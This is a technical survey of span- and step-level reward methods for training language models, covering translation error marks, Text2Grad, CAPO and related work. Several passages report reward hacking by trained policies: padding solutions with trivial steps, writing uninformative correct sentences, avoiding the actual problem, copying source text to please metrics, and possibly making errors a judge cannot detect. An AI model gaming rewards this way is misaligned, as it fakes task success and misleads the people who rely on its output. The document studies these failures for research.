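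For a span with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), multiplied by the severity weight. When the loss is applied to the whole span, the model's own probabilities determine which token is penalized most. In one example, a system wrote "disguise" instead of "adversity", and the vocabulary splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.3, and "guise" 0.99 once "dis" is there. A separate loss on each token would push down the model's raw score for "guise" about three times as hard as its score for "dis", although "guise" is the natural way to finish the word. The loss on the whole span pushes down the score for "dis" 70 times as hard as the score for "guise". Ramos and colleagues' map gives both tokens the same reward and relies on the value function to distinguish between them.

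Zhang and colleagues tested a 602-million-parameter model with MetricX, a learned metric on which lower is better. On English–German, the score fell from 4.20 to 3.57 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations, and to 2.94 with Training with Annotations. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse translations, reached 3.79. Most of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from ignoring text after the first error, which improved the score from 3.33 to 2.94. Penalizing the errors instead of skipping them contributed only 0.16. On Chinese–English, neither step changed the MetricX score significantly.

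How strongly the loss lowers a marked span's probability also matters. A simpler loss, log p, keeps pushing the probability down just as hard after the span has become unlikely, and it gave a worse score of 3.48 on English–German. In PPO, clipping limits these repeated reductions, and an error that has become unlikely seldom appears in new samples.

Zhang and colleagues chose human marks partly because their own critic was poor. When they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with marked translations of the same source text, only 14% of the characters it marked were in human-marked errors. Error tokens made up 11% to 14% of the WMT training translations, so random marks there would be almost as precise. They did not compare their method with reinforcement learning or collect human ratings of the results, and MetricX had been trained on marks from the same WMT years. COMET-20, which had not been trained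 on those marks, also gave the method better scores on English–German. A fixed set of human marks avoids the critic's errors during training, but it covers other systems' mistakes and is not updated as the policy's own mistakes change.

### Span rewards in 2026

The most prominent use of span rewards so far is in TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models from Google. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), two critics mark spans during training. One is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on MQM data to do AutoMQM, a method introduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) for finding translation errors with a language model. The other is the policy's base model, prompted to mark phrases that a native speaker would not use. Training converts the marks into token advantages, adds them to advantages from whole-translation scores, and normalizes the sum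 over the batch.

The AutoMQM rewards use the standard MQM penalties, which had not helped NLLB. Here they are combined with whole-translation scores, which can penalize an omission that has no token to mark and can also reward the policy for good translations. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025) gives a related reason for combining the two kinds of feedback. Selecting translations only by whether one pronoun was right allowed sentences that were otherwise poor, while a score for the whole sentence barely changed when a pronoun was wrong.

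Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma with the Gemma 3 model of the same size in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma had clearly lower error scores in seven, including English–Marathi (3.1 against 4.7). The two models scored about the same in both pairs with German as the target. TranslateGemma did worse on Japanese–English (13.4 against 11.6) because it mistranslated more names. These results reflect the whole training process, including fine-tuning on new data, so they don't show how much the token rewards contributed.

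Two other recent systems use either severity or dense rewards, but not both. The judge for *Hy-MT2* (2026) lists errors and deducts points from 100 according to their severity, but the policy receives only the final score. *PAMT* (2026) trains a model that reasons before it translates, and rewards each reasoning step by how much it raises the predicted probability of the reference translation. It spreads that reward evenly over the step's tokens and needs no error marks.

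Training without references depends more heavily on the critic. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100 even though the task called for Chinese. Training on whole-translation scores from reference-free metrics also led some policies to copy the source sentence, so Liu and colleagues added checks for the output language and for words without a counterpart in the source. Token rewards from the same critics could miss the same errors.

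Better critics are now available. In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) trained error detectors on labels generated by a language model, and these located errors better than detectors trained on human marks. Popov and colleagues' best system merges the marks of three large models. It found 60% of the errors an expert had marked, and 46% of its marks matched the expert's. A second expert did worse on both measures. The system costs about a twentieth as much as expert annotation, but using it in training would require several calls to large models for every translation the policy samples.

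## Written critiques turned into span rewards

xCOMET grades each token without giving a reason. In Text2Grad, the critic first writes a short critique of the answer and then lists the phrases that the critique is about. Wang and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, short Python programs and answers to open-ended questions.

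### From a critique to a reward

GPT-4o first annotates a sample of answers. For a summary, Wang and colleagues prompt it to work through a list of questions, such as which key points the summary captures and what it leaves out. GPT-4o then writes a one-paragraph critique and copies out up to two phrases that greatly improve the summary and up to two that harm it. A phrase can count as harmful because it is inaccurate, repetitive or badly worded, or because something more important could have taken its place.

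That last reason makes it possible to penalize an omission, which has no tokens of its own. In one example, GPT-4o criticizes a summary for leaving out a writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. It lists "200 page unpublished novel" as a good phrase, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor ones. The critique doesn't call either poor phrase false, so GPT-4o probably chose them as details that the missing one could replace. If each word is one token, the good phrase adds 4 and the poor phrases subtract 7, for a total of −3.

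For programs, the prompt to GPT-4o also includes whether the code passed its unit tests and, if it failed, the test and the error output. Annotating all three datasets cost $72.65, or less than half a cent per answer, while Wu and colleagues paid a person $1.65 per answer. GPT-4o misquoted the answer in 0.9% to 2.5% of the phrases it listed, and a program removed those phrases.

Wang and colleagues then train a critic, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, to write the same kind of critique and lists. The policy is also an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to find faults in a program by reading the code, whereas GPT-4o had test results to help it.

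Finally, PPO trains the policy. Each token in a good phrase earns +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and every other token 0, and the policy is also penalized for drifting from the original model. There is no outcome reward, so a program that passes every test earns a positive reward only if the critic lists some of its code as good. Allowing at most two good phrases per summary limits how much the policy can gain by writing more text for the critic to approve.

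Wang and colleagues define a "natural language gradient" in which these numbers directly weight each token's update. In training, however, they treat the numbers as rewards, so a correct token before a poor phrase can still become less likely.

### A program with a missing check

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a function called match_parens. It takes two strings of parentheses and checks whether joining them in some order gives a balanced string, as described in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022), which also uses this exercise. The answer is yes for "()(" and ")", and no for ")" and ")".

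A correct program in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) joins two strings in both orders and reads each result from left to right. A counter goes up at every opening parenthesis and down at every closing one. A joined string is balanced if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. The program needs both orders because ")" and "(" can form either ")(", which is unbalanced, or "()", which is balanced.

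The policy's first attempt looped over the first string and never checked the two joined strings. With standard PPO, the program received a single score of −2, and the policy still left out the checks after several updates. Text2Grad's critic marked the loop and wrote that the code did not check the strings in both orders. Wang and colleagues report that one update then changed only the marked lines and the new program passed all the tests.

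The missing checks had no tokens to mark, so the critic had to mark the loop. Its explanation included the solution, but the policy received only a −1 on each token of the loop. The policy could write the correct version only because it already gave that version some probability, or because other rewards in training had made it more likely. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* instead uses training over several turns, with the feedback available as text.

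The account of a single update is probably simplified, because the learning rate for code was 0.0000005, and one step at that rate would normally change the probabilities only slightly. Wang and colleagues also write that the rest of the program received positive rewards, but under their rule it would receive 0 unless the critic had listed it as good.

### Results on three tasks

The table compares Text2Grad with the model before reinforcement learning and with PPO using one score per answer. It also includes a version in which GPT-4o listed phrases without first reasoning about the answer.

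| Task and measure | Before RL | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average pass rate (%) | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Questions, MT-Bench | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Text2Grad raised ROUGE-L, whereas ROUGE-1 fell when Cao and colleagues trained on their critic's marks. The two critics used different criteria. GPT-4o's instructions favor phrases that capture the post's key details, which a human summary is also likely to contain.

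The code average covers two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and a version of each with additional tests. Most of the gain over PPO came from MBPP, where the pass rate rose from 68.5% to 73.3%, and from 55.8% to 61.6% with the additional tests. On HumanEval with additional tests, the paper's text reports a gain of 3.6 points, but its table lists scores of 61.6% and 61.0%, a difference of 0.6 points, or one of HumanEval's 164 problems.

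One of those problems is to compute a "special factorial", the product of all the factorials from n! down to 1!, which is 288 for n = 4. The PPO policy wrote a program for the ordinary factorial, which returns 24. The original model had used the right formula but forgot to import the library it needed. Text2Grad's policy got both the formula and the import right. Wang and colleagues selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such improvements were.

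AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare answers, and a GPT-4 model also judged the summaries, giving Text2Grad a win rate 12% higher than PPO's. These judges may share the critic's preferences, since the critic learned from GPT-4o. ARC-Challenge is better evidence because its science questions have known answers. Text2Grad beat PPO by 1.7 points on it.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of placing rewards on phrases, because part of Text2Grad's advantage may come from a better-informed critic. Its critic learned from GPT-4o's detailed critiques, while the reward models for PPO learned from pairs of better and worse answers. For code, these pairs mostly matched a program that passed its tests with one that failed. Ramos and colleagues' single-score baseline used the critic's marks, but the PPO baseline here did not use them at all.

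On summaries, Text2Grad reached its best reward after 75% of the training steps and PPO after 97%. Each Text2Grad step took 11% longer because the critic had to write a critique, which reduces the saving in training time to about 14%. Wang and colleagues attribute the faster learning partly to discounting, which weakens a score at the end of an answer more than a mark near the error. However, the two policies learned from different rewards, so Text2Grad's earlier plateau doesn't show that its policy reached a given quality sooner.

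### Changing which tokens get rewards

Leaving out the teacher's reasoning hurt most on code. The policy's average fell to 59.2%, below PPO and below the 61.1% it had scored before any reinforcement learning. On summaries, the same change lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.016, and the policy still beat PPO.

In another experiment on summaries, GPT-4o labeled individual tokens instead of phrases. It gave a positive or negative label to about 70% of tokens, compared with about 30% in the standard method. The policy's ROUGE-L after training was 0.196, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Many of the labels were on verbs and function words such as "the" or "of". These words are seldom right or wrong by themselves, and labeling them added noise to the advantages.

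The experiment also changed the unit from phrases to single tokens, so this result doesn't show that labeling more text is always harmful. More than twice as many tokens received +1 or −1, which would also have made the rewards larger relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. Marking 70% of a summary in well-chosen phrases might have worked better.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving some tokens in a phrase more weight than others. One version gave nouns and verbs the full reward and other words a fifth of it, and ROUGE-L fell to 0.237. Another gave the first token the full reward and reduced it evenly to a tenth at the last, on the theory that the first mistake leads to the others. In a five-token phrase, the penalties would be 1, 0.775, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.1. This version had a ROUGE-L of 0.253. Both scores were below PPO's.

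The second result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues' translation method concentrates the penalty on the token where a wrong word begins. But PPO's value function can already identify that token, so weighting it again may be unnecessary. The declining weights also reduce the average reward in a phrase by 45%, and Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of smaller rewards separately.

The dataset of Reddit summaries already contained written comments from people, so Wang and colleagues could use these in place of GPT-4o's critiques. Phrases based on the human comments worked almost as well, with a ROUGE-L of 0.286 against 0.291 for phrases based on GPT-4o's critiques. This suggests that the method can learn from people's judgments and does not depend on copying GPT-4o's preferences.

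### How often the critic is right

Wang and colleagues checked the trained critic by comparing its marks with GPT-4o's, token by token, and by asking people whether its critiques and marks were correct. In the table, precision is the share of tokens the critic marked as poor that GPT-4o also marked as poor. Recall is the share of tokens GPT-4o marked as poor that the critic also marked as poor.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Human agreement |
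|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.84 | 0.71 | 94% |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.46 | 0.22 | 82% |

On open-ended questions, the critic missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o labeled as poor, but human annotators agreed with the critic 82% of the time. Three annotators reviewed 100 examples per task and judged whether the critique was accurate and supported the marked phrases. They did not have to find errors that the critic had missed, so low recall would not lower their agreement.

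Low precision is compatible with high agreement for a different reason, which is that GPT-4o's limited list can omit valid errors. Suppose a summary contains three weak phrases, each seven tokens long. GPT-4o, limited to two phrases, lists the first and second, and the critic lists the second and third. Precision and recall are both 0.5, although a reader would accept every mark.

The exact boundaries matter too. In a test on open-ended questions, the critic marked 528 poor phrases. Of these, 167 matched one of GPT-4o's phrases exactly and 274 partly overlapped with one. Together they make up 84%, which is close to the human figure. A reader may accept a phrase that begins three words too early, but in training each of those three words gets a reward of −1. The token-level figures are therefore a better guide to what the policy learns from. Boundaries were less of a problem in code, where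 79% of the segments the critic marked as errors overlapped with GPT-4o's by at least 90%.

The human figures may also overstate how accurate the marks are. The annotators read the critic's explanation along with its marks, and a plausible explanation can make a doubtful mark look right. Wang and colleagues are also unclear about whose marks the annotators judged. They present the agreement rates as a test of the trained critic, but elsewhere cite them as evidence that GPT-4o's annotations are good. If the annotators judged GPT-4o's marks, then GPT-4o was usually right and the smaller critic often failed to copy it, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

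### A few precise marks or many loose ones

Wang and colleagues argue that the quality of the marked phrases matters more than how much text they cover. This is plausible when there is no outcome reward. A missed error gets a reward of 0, and the critic may catch the same mistake in another answer, but a false mark makes the policy less likely to produce correct text. The argument is weaker if the critic always misses a certain kind of error, because the policy then never receives a penalty for it.

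A rough test is to compare the critics trained with and without GPT-4o's reasoning. Their precision and recall imply the following numbers of correct and false marks for every 100 tokens that GPT-4o labeled poor.

| Task | GPT-4o's reasoning | Correct marks | False marks | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | yes | 71 | 14 | 66.1 |
| Code | no | 78 | 26 | 59.2 |
| Open-ended questions | yes | 22 | 26 | 34.7 (AlpacaEval) |
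| Open-ended questions | no | 35 | 53 | 28.6 (AlpacaEval) |
| Summaries | yes | 43 | 31 | 0.291 (ROUGE-L) |
| Summaries | no | 40 | 35 | 0.275 (ROUGE-L) |

On code and open-ended questions, the critic trained with reasoning found fewer errors but made about half as many false marks, and the policy trained with it did better. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, would not have predicted this. It is almost the same for the two code critics (0.77 and 0.76), and on open-ended questions it is higher for the critic that produced the worse policy. On summaries, reasoning improved both precision and recall, so those results can't show which matters more.

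These results support the argument but don't prove it, because reasoning also changed the labels that the critics learned from. When GPT-4o compared the two sets of marks for code, it rated those made with reasoning better 72% of the time and those made without it better 21%. The policy might have improved even with the same number of false marks, because the labels identified more important errors. Removing some of the correct marks at random would test the effect of recall alone, and other researchers have tested the effect of false marks by adding them deliberately.

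Precision also matters more in some tasks than in others. The code critic trained without reasoning had a precision of 0.75, but its policy ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. The critic for open-ended questions had a precision of only 0.46, and its policy improved. Many of the marks counted as false on open-ended answers were probably reasonable criticisms that GPT-4o had not listed, or had slightly wrong boundaries. When a false mark penalizes a good phrase in an essay, the policy can also replace that phrase with another good one, while changing one correct line of code can make the whole program fail.

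## Marking wrong steps in mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to most school and competition mathematics problems, but it can't check the steps that lead to it. In one problem from the CAPO paper, Mary and Jenna each roll a twenty-sided die. Mary wins if her number divides Jenna's, and Jenna wins if hers divides Mary's. The problem asks how many pairs of rolls let both win. Two rolls divide each other only if they are equal, so the answer is 20.

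Xie and colleagues designed CAPO, published in August 2025, to distinguish between solutions that an outcome reward scores the same. For example, one solution worked out that the numbers must be equal, but then counted the equal pairs as 20 − 1 = 19. Another sorted the rolls into primes, squares and other numbers and arrived at 50. An outcome reward gives these two the same score. A third solution gave the right answer after a confused argument about which numbers have factors, and an outcome reward scores it as highly as a sound solution.

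### From a list of steps to a reward

The policies had between one and seven billion parameters. The critics were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, two general models that Xie and colleagues used without further training. For each problem, the policy writes 16 solutions, and a program splits each one into numbered steps at the line breaks. The critic receives the steps and a reference solution. It is prompted to judge first whether the solution is correct, and to list the numbers of the wrong steps only if it is not. A step that correctly uses an earlier wrong result does not count as wrong.

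Every token starts with a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tokens in steps the critic marked then lose 1. In the solution that ended in 19, the tokens in the miscounted step would get −1 and the others 0, if the critic marked only that step.

CAPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing them across all tokens in the group. Suppose a group has four solutions of 100 tokens each. Two have the right answer, and the critic marks 20 tokens in one. The other two have wrong answers, with 20 marked tokens in one and 80 in the other. The average token reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.27.

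| Token | Reward | Advantage in CAPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unmarked step | +2 | +1.02 | +1 |
| Right answer, marked step | +1 | +0.24 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, unmarked step | 0 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, marked step | −1 | −1.34 | −1 |

In this group, a step marked as wrong in a correct answer still becomes more likely, but by much less than the steps around it. Unmarked steps in a wrong answer lose about half as much probability as they do with GRPO.

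The marks have the most influence when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from such a group without them. If every answer is right and the critic marks a tenth of the tokens, the marked tokens get an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33. If it marks only a hundredth, the marked tokens get about −9.9. A single false mark in an otherwise clean group can therefore strongly penalize a correct step, although clipping limits how much one update can change the model.

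Such marks are probably rare in solutions with right answers, because the critic lists wrong steps only if it has judged the solution incorrect. The confused solution to the dice problem would lose reward only if the critic judged it incorrect for its bad reasoning, despite its right answer.

The paper also includes an example in which the critic marks a wrong answer. The problem asks for the value of v that makes (−21 − √301)/10 a root of 5x² + 21x + v, and the reference solution gives 7. The policy's first mistake is in step 3, where it puts a minus sign in front of the 21x term. The critic misses that mistake but marks step 5, which follows correctly from step 3, and most of the later steps, because the error carried through to them. Its prompt explicitly rules out marking steps for that reason. In this case the tokens with the wrong sign would get 0 and correct algebra would get −1, though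 one example can't show how often this happens.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Earlier methods usually got their step scores from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The first of these models learned from human labels, and later ones learned from labels produced by sampling. To label a step this way, a program stops the solution after that step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of correct answers as the label. If seven of eight continuations from "the numbers must be equal" reach the correct answer, 20, that step gets a score of 0.875. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires many continuations of every step.

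This score predicts success, much as PPO's value function does. It can therefore be high for a step containing an error that the model usually corrects later, or low for a true statement that begins an approach the model seldom completes. In principle, predicted success is a better basis for credit assignment than whether the step is correct.

Xie and colleagues object that the predictions are unreliable in practice. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points. The estimate also depends on which model writes the continuations, although that choice doesn't affect whether a step contains an algebra error. A prompted critic can also judge all the steps in one pass, whereas a process reward model needs several.

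Trained process reward models have also done worse than prompted language models on material outside the reward models' training distribution. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites this result from ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. Some training methods discard the location of the errors even when they have step scores. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one that averages the step scores, combines the average with the correctness of the final answer, and gives the whole solution a single reward.

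### Voting over several critiques

The critic samples its critiques, so its critiques of the same solution can list different wrong steps. CAPO usually collects four critiques and combines them. Intersection voting marks a step only if all four critiques list it. Majority voting marks a step if at least half of the critiques list it, which means two of the four. Union voting marks every step that any critique lists.

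To see how different these rules are, suppose each critique has a 70% chance of marking a wrong step and a 20% chance of marking a correct one, independently of the other critiques.

| Rule | Wrong steps marked | Correct steps marked |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 70% | 20% |
| Intersection of four | 24% | 0.2% |
| Majority of four | 92% | 18% |
| Union of four | 99% | 59% |

Under these assumptions, intersection voting removes nearly all false marks but misses most errors. Majority voting finds many more errors than a single critique, with slightly fewer false marks. Real critiques are not independent, because they come from the same model and prompt, so voting cannot correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

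Xie and colleagues tested two, four and eight critiques with intersection voting on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The average score on three benchmarks outside mathematics was 33.2 with two critiques, 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight, compared with 33.9 for GRPO. They report the same upward trend in mathematics, with eight critiques again doing best.

The figures from outside mathematics are weak evidence for voting. Most of the increase comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, where scores rose from 17.5% to 22.1%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The average also rose, from 32.1 to 33.0 and 33.6, in a control that used the extra samples to judge whole solutions without marking any steps.

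### Results on mathematics benchmarks

The scores in the table are averages over three mathematics benchmarks for the two smallest policies and four for the others. The versions with voting used four critiques.

| Policy | Fine-tuning | GRPO | One critique | Intersection | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
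| Llama-3-3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

Both voting rules beat GRPO for every policy. A single critique gave most of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B but scored a point below GRPO on Llama-3-3B, so marks from one critique can make results worse.

Intersection voting worked best for the two smallest policies and majority voting for the two larger ones, except that union voting, which makes the most false marks, did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B, with an average of 35.0. Xie and colleagues suggest that weak policies need reliable marks, while strict voting restricts what stronger policies can explore. The results for the small policies fit the Text2Grad experiments, where critics with fewer false marks produced better policies, but the result for Qwen2.5-7B does not. Missed errors may do more harm in mathematics, where one wrong step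 usually spoils the answer, but that would apply to small policies too.

The averages depend heavily on small competition sets. About half of the gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem exam where the score rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or roughly two more problems solved. On Llama-3-3B, the score rose from 16.9% to 26.8% on AMC 2023 but stayed at 44.6% on MATH-500, a broader set. An earlier version of the paper included two more benchmarks, and majority voting raised the average over all six from 25.8 to 28.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.2 to 18.7 on Llama-3-3B.

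CAPO's largest gain over GRPO was on Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO did no better than fine-tuning. CAPO can learn from groups in which all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, which may have helped particularly with this model.

A CAPO-trained policy can still reach a right answer through wrong steps. Xie and colleagues present one such solution as an example of clear and robust reasoning. The problem asks for the angle between the lines 2x = 3y = −z and 6x = −y = −4z, which have directions (3, 2, −6) and (2, −12, −3). The policy instead wrote (3, 2, −3) and (1, −6, −3). It got the correct answer of 90 degrees only because the dot product happens to be zero for both pairs.

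### When step penalties compete with the right answer

A policy can avoid step penalties by making fewer mistakes or by writing more steps that are unlikely to contain one. If the penalty is large enough, the second strategy can increase its reward even if the solution never reaches the answer. Xie and colleagues tested four penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, always with a reward of 2 for a right answer.

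| Penalty | Marked token, right answer | Marked token, wrong answer | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 | 25.4 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 25.2 |
| 5 | −3 | −5 | 23.2 |

GRPO scored 25.4 on the same four benchmarks. With a penalty of 5, the policy learned to write long, simple, correct steps. Solutions became longer and the average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell.

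The earlier group of four solutions shows how this can happen. With a penalty of 5, the group's average token reward falls from 0.7 to −0.5. Unmarked tokens in wrong answers still have a reward of 0, which is now above average, so their advantage rises from −0.55 to +0.17 and the update makes them more likely. The advantage of marked tokens in right answers falls from +0.24 to −0.87.

Xie and colleagues recommend keeping the penalty below the outcome reward, so that every token in a right answer gets a higher reward than any token in a wrong one. With a penalty of 2, a marked token in a right answer and an unmarked token in a wrong one both get 0. This reasoning is sound, but the benchmark scores support it only at the most extreme penalty. Scores for the first three penalties are within 0.7 points of each other, and a penalty of 2 scored best on MATH-500. CAPO with a penalty of 1 scored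 26.4 elsewhere in the paper, so differences of half a point mean little.

Longer solutions don't necessarily indicate a problem. With a penalty of 1, CAPO's solutions also became longer than GRPO's, and accuracy rose. Researchers have to compare the rewards with the share of right answers to tell whether the added length is a problem.

Directly rewarding correct steps creates a stronger incentive to pad. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps rated correct, and policies split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise that share. Policies in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) wrote correct sentences that added no information, which the paper addressed by penalizing repeated returns to the same earlier sentence. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that earned high scores for steps of general thinking while avoiding solving the problem. It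 also describes the opposite failure, in which a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps led the policy to write everything as one step. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), lists both patterns as known forms of reward hacking that do not improve the answers.

CAPO gives no explicit bonus for a correct step, which removes the most obvious way to exploit it. But normalization can still give unmarked tokens a positive advantage, as it did with the penalty of 5.

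The best balance may change during training. Xie and colleagues argue that step marks help least early on, when a weak policy can write several correct steps and still fail. Later, when many solutions reach the right answer, the marks can help distinguish good reasoning from bad. CAPO nevertheless keeps the same weights throughout training.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found the reverse order in training agents to edit videos. After update 30, the reward for good intermediate behavior kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight on the intermediate-behavior reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The average score across three task types was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

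The two findings are compatible if they differ because of what each process reward encourages. The video agent earned reward for inspecting and reflecting, and each of these actions used up part of a limited budget. A penalty for false statements doesn't reward extra actions in the same way, at least while it stays small.

Yang and colleagues make the step marks much smaller than the outcome reward. A right answer earns 3. A correct step adds 0.5 divided by the number of steps in the solution, and a wrong step subtracts the same amount, so each mark in a ten-step solution is worth 0.05. Because of this division, splitting a solution into more steps earns no extra reward per token. The marks hardly matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. They have their main effect when all the outcomes are the same, because the outcome reward then has no effect and normalization enlarges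 the small differences between the marks.

Yang and colleagues also changed the normalization. BoT-GRPO counts each solution equally toward the group average, whereas CAPO counts a 1,000-token solution ten times as much as a 100-token one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic, policies of about three billion parameters scored up to 8.1 percentage points higher in pass@k on AIME problems than with GRPO, in half as many training steps. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

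### How much comes from the larger critic

CAPO's critics had about ten times as many parameters as the largest policy and about 70 times as many as the smallest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critics' greater mathematical ability rather than from penalizing particular steps.

Xie and colleagues compared CAPO with a version of GRPO that also used a generative model, but only to judge whether each solution was correct as a whole. Training combined this judgment with the rule-based check of the final answer. This version averaged 31.1 on Qwen2.5-7B and 21.2 on Llama-3-3B, no better than plain GRPO, so adding a generative model to training is evidently not enough by itself.

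However, this control can't settle the question. The rule-based check has already established whether the answer is right, so a second overall verdict adds very little information, while a list of wrong steps adds much more, including how many there are. A closer control would turn the same step marks into one score per solution, as Ramos and colleagues did with translation errors. If CAPO still did better, it would be because of where the penalties fall. Using a critic of the same size as the policy, like the Llama 2 model that Cao and colleagues trained on its own marks, would show how much the larger critic contributes.

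Another experiment removed the reference solution from the critic's prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B and intersection voting, the mathematics average was 32.4 without the reference and 33.1 with it. The same method scored 33.7 in the main results, so the reference made no clear difference. The critic may be able to find most errors at this level unaided. The marks may also help without being very accurate, and the critic's mistakes on the quadratic make that hard to rule out.

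Methods without a larger critic have also improved on GRPO, which suggests at least some of the benefit comes from finer credit assignment. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token influences the policy's final answer, then increases the advantage of influential tokens and reduces that of others, keeping the total the same. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) compares the policy's internal activations in right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and uses the distance between them to find the spans where the reasoning goes wrong. In InT, a method in Zhang's survey, the policy proposes changes to its own steps, and a step gets more credit if changing it alters the result.

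These methods depend on differences between solutions that the policy can already write. If the policy makes the same conceptual error every time, there is no correct solution to compare with, but a more capable critic can still recognize the error.

### Step penalties in geometry

*Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan et al., September 2026) adapts CAPO to geometry problems that require extra lines in the diagram. Its eight-billion-parameter policy, GeoWeave, writes some reasoning, redraws the diagram, and continues reasoning from the new image. Right answers on these problems are not strong evidence of sound reasoning. For two earlier models, only 52% and 69% of right answers had error-free working.

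GeoWeave uses CAPO's weights of 2 and 1, with Gemini-3.5-Flash as the critic. The critic looks for misread diagrams, unhelpful constructions, faulty logic and miscalculations, and can give a step a partial error weight between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues normalize over steps instead of tokens, so a long step counts no more toward the average than a short one. The penalties apply only to text, and a separate term keeps the policy's drawing ability from drifting.

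| Training | Right answers (%) | Reasoning with no errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.6 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without step penalties | 60.3 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with step penalties | 62.6 | 66.3 |

The step penalties raised answer accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 14 of the 600 test problems, and raised the share of solutions with no errors found by 20 points. If the 20-point gain is accurate, the policy had often been reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the penalties corrected much of this.

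The judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, is from the same family as the critic and may miss the same kinds of error. With step penalties, solutions whose reasoning was judged flawless became more common than solutions with right answers, so at least 3.7% of solutions had a wrong answer but no reasoning error that the judge detected. Some of these may have misread a diagram, which the benchmark scores separately. In others, the policy may have learned to make mistakes that a Gemini model doesn't detect.

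## Penalizing unsupported facts in answers based on documents

Many language-model products answer questions using documents, such as a company's accounts, that a user or search system supplies. The answers can still contain hallucinations, here meaning statements that the documents contradict or do not support. A critic can look for them by comparing each statement with the documents, much as CAPO's critic could consult a reference solution.

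*BALTO*, by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, first measures how much of a model's text is hallucinated. The researchers used FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must rest on figures in the documents, and had Qwen3-8B answer each question eight times. On average, hallucinations made up 2.77% of an answer's tokens, and the median was 1.87%. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one answer with a hallucination.

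If 2.77% of a 400-token answer is hallucinated, about 11 tokens are wrong, but a failing score for the whole answer also penalizes the other 389. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) describes the same problem in models that work with images as well as text. Pass-or-fail scores also waste every group in which all eight answers fail, because those answers all get the same score. Groups with errors in at least five of the eight answers produced 76.6% of all hallucinations.

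### From a claim to the wrong tokens

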